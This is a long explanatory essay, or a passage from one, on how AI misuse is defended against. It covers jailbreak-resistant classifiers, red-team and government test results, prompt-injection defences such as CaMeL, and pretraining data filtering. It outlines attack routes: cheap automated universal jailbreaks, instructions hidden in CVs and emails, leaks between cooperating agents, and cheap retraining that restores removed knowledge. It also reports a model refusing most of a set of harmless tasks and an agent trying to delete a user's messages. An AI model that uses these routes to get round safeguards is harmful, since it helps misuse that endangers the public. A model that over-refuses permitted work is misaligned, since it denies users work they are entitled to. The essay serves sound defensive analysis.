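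The probabilities of failure at each step can't be multiplied this way if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because it works on every step for the same reason and the failures are no longer independent. This is why researchers who guard against the use of AI to make weapons care much more about universal jailbreaks than about a single bad answer.

### Cheaper filters with fewer shared faults

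Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, addressed both the computing power the earlier filters required and their vulnerability to attack. Further red-teaming had shown that attackers could exploit the use of separate filters, because the input filter did not see the answer and the output filter did not see the question. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two with a single filter that read the whole exchange. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the filtering used 50 per cent more computing power.

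To reduce computation, the system uses a cascade, in which a lightweight detector checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computation. The detector can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final design, the detector is a linear probe on the model's activations. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate filter model, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

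On a collection of earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores also correlated less with those of a separate filter than two separate filters' scores did with each other, so the shared blind spot in the calculation above was smaller. Combining the probe with a small filter stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary filters, although the probe added almost no computation. A second check seems to help more when it examines a different kind of evidence instead of the same words.

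The complete system needed about 40 times less computing than the single exchange filter, which used the most of any design in the study, and about 29 times less than the older pair of filters. If the older pair added about a quarter to the computing needed for an answer, the new system would add less than 1 per cent. Companies other than the largest can now afford such filters, at least for the subjects they cover.

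Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement apparently came before the cascade and the probes.

The claim that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak uses a strict definition of the term. They made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours to get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and counted it as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as the unguarded model did. The claim means that no single attack met that threshold on all eight questions. One attack, found after 30 hours, met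 it on more than five, and Cunningham and colleagues class it as a high-risk vulnerability. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a subject, and this attack seems to qualify under that definition.

One such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts was the lowest rate of any design in the study. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found between three and four, so luck may account for part of the difference. Results also depend on the attackers' skill and resources. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in an earlier version of the cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

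### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, employs experts of that sort. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The report also contains some of the best evidence for layered safeguards. For two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The testers broke the older system with a public attack, but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

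Companies achieved this by working on safeguards, and AISI found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more resistant to attack. The work has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a member of AISI's red team, describes one model whose safeguards took the team about 5 hours to defeat on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Safety documents that show a product to be very secure and social media screenshots that show it to be very weak can therefore both be accurate.

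AISI's results from 2026 show that attackers are improving too. In February, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries, and against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 for about $210. Those figures exclude months of expert research, and the attack needed more than 600,000 queries, made from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The companies would probably have closed an ordinary account after repeated alarms, long before the attack succeeded. AISI advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that checks each exchange separately is poorly suited to detecting this kind of attack. These results support adding more layers of safeguards instead of relying on a single filter, even a very good one.

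Later that year, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks the testers reported. About three weeks after the release, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI used an automated toolkit that combined widely known techniques, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find universal jailbreaks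 in every subject tested.

These results are compatible, because experts inventing attacks for a particular system will find weaknesses that a toolkit of familiar techniques misses. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and warns that a good score does not prove a model is secure. But these limits do not easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between competing products, and FAR.AI credits the stronger results to over a year of investment in layered defences. The gap is probably the best single piece of evidence that layers make misuse harder.

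An attacker whom Claude refuses can go to Grok, or to an open-weight model with no filters, which reduces the benefit of Claude's safeguards. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable systems still delays the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, and that governments and laboratories can use the delay to prepare. That seems right, but it means the value of one company's filters depends on how far the unprotected models lag behind.

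### Why weapons are an easier subject than bullying

Nearly all the good results above concern biological and chemical weapons, which suit filters unusually well. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can set a strict threshold without annoying many customers. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend for this reason. Computer security is harder to filter because attackers and defenders make similar requests. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It concedes that the new safeguards also get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

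With self-harm, sexual content and bullying, the words alone often don't show whether a message is harmful. "Nobody would miss you" might be a line for the school play, a message that a pupil wants help sending, or one that she received an hour ago. A rule can separate mustard from mustard gas, but one that separates these cases is much harder to write. An exchange filter can separate them only if the conversation happens to include the relevant facts. Whether a sexual message is harmful may depend on the ages of the people involved and on whether both agreed to it, which the filter may have no way to determine.

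Filters also make more mistakes for each success, because the harmful answers are rare among many similar harmless ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it produce new answers to real past conversations and estimated how many would break OpenAI's rules without filters. The forecast was about 9 in every 100,000 turns for harassment, 20 for mental health and 70 for sexual content. A mental-health filter that caught 90 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest would stop about 18 bad answers and 1,000 acceptable ones in every 100,000 turns. A chemistry student whose answer is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes, but some of those 1,000 answers would have gone to people in distress who had finally started to talk.

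The argument that an attacker must get past the safeguards many times also fails for bullying. A weapon may need dozens of correct answers, but one cruel message or one faked nude picture of a classmate can cause harm immediately. A safeguard that lets through one attempt in a hundred may ruin a weapons project but still allow a determined bully to succeed within hours.

Advocates of filters can reasonably reply that most people in a difficult conversation about self-harm are not trying to defeat the filter, so it does not have to withstand thousands of hours of expert effort, and good average accuracy would already help. Instead of blocking the conversation, the filter can send it to a more careful model or prompt the chatbot to offer a helpline, and a false alarm then harms the user much less than a refusal would. Developers of products for pupils and teenagers rely on filters for subjects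 like this. But a filter that withstands attempts to get answers about nerve agents may still fail to recognise a frightened fourteen-year-old, so developers have to test for that separately, with conversations like the ones such a child would have.

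## The security-engineering case against relying on the model

Training and filters make harmful outputs less likely. Security engineers tend to assume that one will occur eventually, and ask what it could do. If an email assistant can write only to people in its owner's address book, a planted instruction can't make it email the whole mailbox to a stranger, even if the model follows it.

When these engineers say that nobody designed language models with security in mind, they mean that no part of a model controls who may do what, not that developers are careless about safety. The caution a model learns in training is a tendency spread across billions of numbers. An engineer can measure that tendency, but she can't inspect it as she would a lock.

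### Four yardsticks

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for secure systems, three of which matter most here. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* define least privilege as operating with the smallest set of powers needed for the job. Safe defaults means denying access unless it has been permitted. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Keeping instructions separate from data, which is not one of the eight, has become just as basic because many kinds of break-in exploit a failure to do it.

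A model on its own does badly by these standards. In an assistant that can read and send email, the owner's request and a stranger's message enter the same prompt, and the model can call the same tools in response to either, so the stranger's text in effect has the owner's powers. The model also allows requests by default when it should refuse them, because safety tuning teaches it exceptions to a general readiness to answer. Finally, the model has no place to check every access. Any sentence in the prompt can affect any later word of the answer, and no step in the computation checks whether that sentence has the authority to do so.

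The system around the model can do much better. Rescorla explains that a model can only request an email, by writing specially structured text. An ordinary program, the agent wrapper, reads the request and carries it out. Programmers can give the wrapper a list of permitted tools and make it check every call. The constructive proposals below all rely on software of this kind.

### The database query and the CV

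The fourth yardstick, separating instructions from data, is the hardest for a language model to meet. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with the much older SQL injection. The centre published the article in December 2025.

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A recruitment site, for example, might let staff look up applicants by surname, and a careless programmer might build each command by pasting in whatever the user typed. If someone types database commands instead of a surname, the database runs them and may expose or alter every record it holds. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years.

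The fix is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the typed text separately, as a value to go in the gap. Whatever the user types, the database looks for an applicant with that surname, and at worst it finds nobody. This doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also works against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Now suppose the site adds an assistant built on a language model. The developer's prompt asks whether a candidate meets the job's requirements, followed by the candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the assistant to approve it for interview. The developer has no gap to put the CV in. She can place markers around it and train the model to disregard instructions between them, and David C agrees that such measures make attacks harder. But the markers are just more tokens, and the hidden line shifts the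 probabilities of the model's answer just as the rest of the CV does. She also can't block the CV's influence, because an assistant whose answer didn't depend on the CV would be useless.

David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, an attacker tricks a program into doing something the attacker has no power to do directly. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C argues that they cannot fix a language model in the same way. He recommends that they reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keep models out of any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

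He also passes on a rule from the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job candidate can't read other people's CVs or approve interviews, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it reads that candidate's CV.

David C argues from how models work and gives no failure rate. Someone who trusts training could reply that it is enough to make failures very rare. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, rejects this for security. In his view, stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1 per cent. Whether that is too strict depends on what the attacker gains. An undeserved interview is a nuisance, but one successful transfer from a company's bank account could pay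 for thousands of failed attempts.

### Assume the worst of the model

Rescorla gives similar advice but argues for it differently. Besides the unpredictability of models, he stresses that many parties contribute to an AI system and have little reason to trust one another. They include the model's provider, the websites that supplied its training data, the company that built the product, whoever wrote the documents that users upload, and the outside services that the system consults. If any of them misbehaves, the whole system can misbehave. Even a tool that transcribes medical appointments may involve a patient, a clinic, a transcription company, a model provider and a records company, and the patient usually has no dealings with the transcription company.

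Ordinary software also connects parties who distrust one another, but it behaves far more predictably than a generative model. When a model connects them, any hostile party that can give it text can look for wording that triggers behaviour the model's designers never saw.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages. One reason is that people are bad at giving instructions. Even lawyers and programmers struggle to be precise when using language meant to be exact, and most people instruct their assistants in a hurry.

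His advice is to analyse an agent as though its model were "maximally malicious". This is a planning assumption, not a claim that models are malicious. It lets one analysis cover a dishonest provider, a planted instruction and an innocent misunderstanding, because the possible damage in each case depends mainly on the powers the designer has given the agent. But the agent's usefulness depends on the same powers. For example, removing an email assistant's ability to delete messages prevents it from deleting the wrong ones, but also stops it from clearing out unwanted ones.

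### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a system called CaMeL to keep more of those powers. CaMeL builds on a design Willison suggested in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Willison's article on CaMeL explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

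The planning model receives only this request. Using a restricted form of Python, it writes a short program that fetches the last email, uses the reading model to extract Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address. It finishes the program before any part of the system opens the email.

Next, an interpreter (ordinary software) runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model and passes it to the reading model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. A planted instruction can still fool the reading model, but it can't add a line to the program. The plan is rather like a parameterised query, because the contents of the email can only fill the gap.

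That leaves a danger that Willison's original design did not account for. An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the address so that the reminder, or a confidential document, goes to them. CaMeL therefore tags every value with capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it. The term is older than CaMeL, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use something. An address taken from an untrusted email inherits the email's untrusted tag. The interpreter applies a policy before sending anything, such as allowing email only to trusted recipients, and can ask the user if the address is unfamiliar.

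In tests, this stops nearly every attack. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, messaging and travel booking and plants hostile instructions in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

In the same run, CaMeL's protection came with a loss of usefulness. With no attack under way, it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A rival's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, though other researchers have also measured large losses. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which compares several defences using OpenAI's GPT-4o, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as the same model with no defence.

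Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and say they have not fully solved prompt injection. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and tired users start to approve everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A good task score for CaMeL therefore means much less if the testers left the policies off, because the plan alone protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them.

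### Designs that give up generality

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for doing this, including code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses.

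| Pattern | How it limits the model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do only what its designer foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Planted text can change the contents of an email, though not add a new action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
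| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only by a label and never reads it | Planted text can corrupt whatever the label stands for |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a full program, which ordinary software runs | Planted text can alter values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take account of everything the user wrote |

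If a recruitment assistant uses one model to read all the CVs together, a hidden instruction in one CV can make the model promote its author and ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only a few fixed items, such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary software can then rank the candidates. A hidden instruction can still inflate its author's own entry, but it can't change the other candidates' entries.

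Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also climb the ranking with a very good-looking CV. The design reduces the threat from a takeover of the whole system to a problem recruiters have always had. That seems a real gain, even though the assistant may still recommend the wrong person.

A recruiter who wants a written comparison of the best candidates is harder to serve. In the proposed solution, a planning model writes sentences with blanks, and models without tools fill in the numbers. The prose will be stiff, and the numbers may still be false.

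### How the designs fared in 2026

CaMeL suits tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". Many newer agents instead operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which is awkward for CaMeL because its planner mustn't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write instructions in advance for many things that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

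On a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of unrestricted leading models, though some small open models improved by up to 19 per cent. Planted text could no longer add actions, but an attacker could still disguise an advertisement so that the program followed a branch the planner had written for something harmless. A policy helps little here, because the same click may close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer.

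Another difficulty appears when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, describes a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. Although each agent followed its own rules, a planted instruction made the system as a whole break them by sending job applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the planted text as untrusted, but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user.

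Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no special protection, 0.2 per cent when each agent had CaMeL, and none with the separate channels. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. If that pattern holds, the design will reduce task success less as models improve.

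The figures for individual models are less favourable to the security engineers' case. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against the older GPT-4.1, but only 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. This makes it harder to justify giving up 13 points of task success to stop attacks that a well-trained model already resists. Peters-Gill and colleagues answer that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that attackers who adapted their methods in a large red-teaming exercise had some success against every leading model tested. Caution may also make a model less useful, since Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

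That answer is persuasive where a single successful attack would do serious harm. For an assistant that sorts recipes, training may well be enough, and the loss of usefulness would be hard to justify.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss indirect leaks, where a secret affects what a program does without being copied. They built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that, within stated limits, secret or untrusted data cannot affect certain results. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

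*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to enforce rules that cover a whole job. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule that every security incident an agent opens must eventually be closed. It may also run a long plan almost to the end before a forbidden step stops it. CaMeLoT checks every path the plan could take before anything runs, and sends the planning model an example of any violation so that it can revise the plan. The check is conservative and will block some safe plans, so over-refusal can occur even in a program that contains no language model.

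These studies suggest that CaMeL's guarantees are real but narrower than the word "guarantee" implies. Most of the failures occurred where CaMeL passed something to a part of the system it did not track, such as a screen or another agent.

### Whether the weakness is permanent

Security engineers usually limit their claim to current models. Rescorla, for instance, writes that a robust defence may be infeasible with current architectures. A future network might carry a label with every token, from the prompt to the answer, showing who wrote it. But it would match the security of a parameterised query only if its designers could guarantee that text labelled as data never works as an instruction. Training a model to prefer the user's instructions makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

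Even a perfect separation would leave a problem, because people sometimes want an assistant to take instructions from a document. "Do what my manager asks in this email" is a reasonable request. Foerster and colleagues identify tasks like this, where the untrusted data specifies the steps, as a basic limitation of designs that separate planning from reading. The system has to know whether the manager wrote the email and how far the manager's authority extends, and it can't determine either from the text alone. Human employees can also misjudge who sent a request or what the sender is entitled to ask for, as when they pay a fraudulent invoice.

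The comparison with databases also makes ordinary software look slightly more secure than it is. Parameterised queries prevent one class of fault, but programmers still produce many others. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted in 1975 that no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems, in a passage quoted in the reading notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. Parameterised queries did not make websites safe immediately either. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of leaks.

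Today's models are "not designed for security," but future models could be. The problem of deciding whose instructions to follow would remain, because it concerns authority rather than neural networks.

### Containing actions and containing words

Limiting privileges restricts what a system can do, but a chatbot that only talks has almost no privileges to remove, and what it tells a user can still be dangerous. If it answers the earlier question about painkillers by describing a fatal overdose, CaMeL would not block the answer, because the plan was to answer the user and the answer went to the user. Assuming that the model is maximally malicious does not help either, because nobody would let such a model talk to a patient.

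Rescorla concedes a version of this point, writing that defences like CaMeL can prevent harmful side effects but not attacks that aim only to change an opinion, such as a hidden request for a favourable review. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the system to business use, also lists manipulated output among CaMeL's gaps. The paper's proposed remedies include filters on prompts and outputs, the kind of imperfect safeguard that CaMeL was meant to avoid.

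System design can control what a chatbot says if the model doesn't write the replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. In the safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the system displays them word for word, so the chatbot can't invent a dose. A user could still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. And because the chatbot can only quote the leaflets, it can't ask whether the user is all right. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a pharmacy's website, but the same design would remove most of what people want from a general chatbot.

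Many products fall between a chatbot that only produces text and an agent that acts. A recruiter who reads the CV before deciding can disregard the recruitment assistant's score. If the company instead connects the score to software that sends rejection letters, a wrong score can deny an applicant an interview, and no one may ever notice the error.

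## The case that safety depends on how a model is used

The harm done by a recruitment assistant's wrong score depends on how the company uses the score, which nobody could learn by examining the model alone. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) generalize this kind of observation, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can sensibly ask whether a model is safe without first specifying a context of use. Their essay is mainly about misuse, but they think the argument also applies, less strongly, to accidents, bias and prompt injection.

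### One email, two senders

Suppose a gym asks a chatbot for a friendly email telling a member that her payment has failed and asking her to follow a link by Friday. A fraudster asks for the same email, then adds a link to a page that imitates the gym's and collects card numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away something like a password, is just a regular email. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, and the model has access to neither. It also can't check who is asking, whether the recipient belongs to the gym, or where the card numbers will go.

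A cleverer model would have the same difficulty. The odds that a request comes from a fraudster are

odds after reading the request = odds before × P(request | fraudster) / P(request | honest sender)

Suppose one in 1,000 people who want such an email is a fraudster (the number is invented). Fraudsters and honest people type the same words, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds that a sender is a fraudster stay at 1 to 999. The model can either refuse, turning away 999 honest people for each fraudster, or help everyone, including the fraudsters.

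Real fraudsters are often less careful. If one asks the model to pose as a bank's security department, the request is more likely to be fraudulent, and safety tuning can train the model to recognize that. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the page and stores the card numbers also has access to much more of the scheme than a chatbot that only writes the email. But the user decides how much to reveal, so the argument still holds for a fraudster who is a little careful.

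Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise accurate news stories for someone who planned to add misleading context. A model asked for an essay on *Macbeth* also cannot detect that the essay is the user's homework.

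Their biological example is less convincing. They argue that most of what an attacker needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was sure never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Certainty would require that, but the weapons filters described earlier block many of the most specific requests while letting nearly all harmless ones through, which makes an attack harder, though not impossible.

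### Where the model is the right place to act

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful however it is used. Their main example is sexual images of children, and they consider it important to train models to refuse to make them. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model doesn't know whether the person in the picture has consented, so it can refuse the harmful requests only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still think this blanket refusal is worthwhile, whereas a blanket refusal to write emails would be hard to justify.

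This comes close to Cullen O'Keefe's reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

The case of intimate images supports him. The model lacks the decisive fact, just as it does with the gym's email, but refusing does little harm to honest users, and a faked picture can do damage as soon as someone shares it. The remaining dispute is over how often refusing without the context does more good than harm. It almost never does for emails, it often does for intimate images, and much of computer security lies somewhere in between.

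Engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices have long judged safety in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach "downstream" and contrasts it with the "upstream" work of AI developers, who mostly test what a model can do. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control on the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

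Some car standards allow engineers to assess a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, only the rear wheels, or an axle. In their experience, covering every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor, so their experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

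McDermid and colleagues nevertheless want to join the two approaches. Upstream testers would report the general ways a model goes wrong, and each product's engineers would work out what those could mean in its setting. For example, AI systems often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. The engineers of a self-driving car trained on French roads would ask whether German road signs differ in size or meaning, and whether the difference could be dangerous. Both sets of findings would go into one safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

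The proposal would make a developer's test results more useful. McDermid and colleagues argue that whether a jailbreak success rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which developers' safety frameworks largely leave out. They apply this even to a rate in the tens of per cent, which looks terrible beside some industries' target of one unsafe failure in a million hours. They admit that their link between the approaches is still speculative. Engineers can specify what a syringe pump should do and then list the ways it might deviate, but a general chatbot has no comparably narrow task to deviate from.

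### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model does not know the context in which people use it. The developer also can't respond to what it learns later, because it has no enforceable filters, no accounts to monitor and no way to recall copies. Safety tuning offers little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but its refusals barely delayed the testers.

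The same openness has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to the provider, and researchers can study its internal workings. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

The danger added by an open release depends partly on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when it was estimated at around three months.

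For cyberattacks, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of 6 to 7 months, from October 2026. These measures differ too much to establish a trend, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Still, all the estimates suggest that safeguards on a closed model delay unguarded access to a new ability by months rather than years.

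Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model's release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other technology. In 2024 they considered the marginal risk of open models substantial for faked intimate images but low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically. The judgment about software now looks dated. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

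### Removing dangerous material before training

The best technical reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that removing the safeguards exposes little of it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For others, software first searched the training documents for a list of terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to check some of those documents again.

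The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost as an obstacle to removing data, but the classifier here used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the models trained without the material did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

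The more important test was whether further training could restore the knowledge. These models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles disabled the circuit breakers mentioned earlier, which interrupt harmful answers, but did not restore the missing biology.

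A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models with the material removed answered well. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Their models were also much weaker than the leading ones, and a multiple-choice test does not show whether a model could help with a real project.

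Later studies found both stronger effects and attacks that required fewer resources. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, so that a useful document could stay in the training data without its few sensitive sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, and only reduced performance to that of a model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are far larger than these. Rathi and Radford could still train their models to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that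 a model needs to know a subject to recognise it.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that analyse proteins instead of text. Developers usually release such models openly, and some of the models could help people design dangerous pathogens. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed the rest of their performance. But a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Further training on the removed proteins restored the ability, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

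Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text and the skill to use it could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this and expected the main obstacle to be getting the text, since the researchers who made the biology test and its companion datasets had spent more than $200,000. An attacker might pay far less for text on a well-documented subject. Nobody has measured how hard it would be to assemble a truly dangerous collection, so the strength of the safeguard is still largely unknown.

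*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported a way to make missing knowledge harder to restore. As well as leaving medical text out, they trained the model to do worse on it throughout pre-training. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after removal alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, which nobody has shown, the computing for an attack would cost perhaps $1,000 or $2,000. A serious group could easily afford that, but finding 20 times as much specialist text might be difficult.

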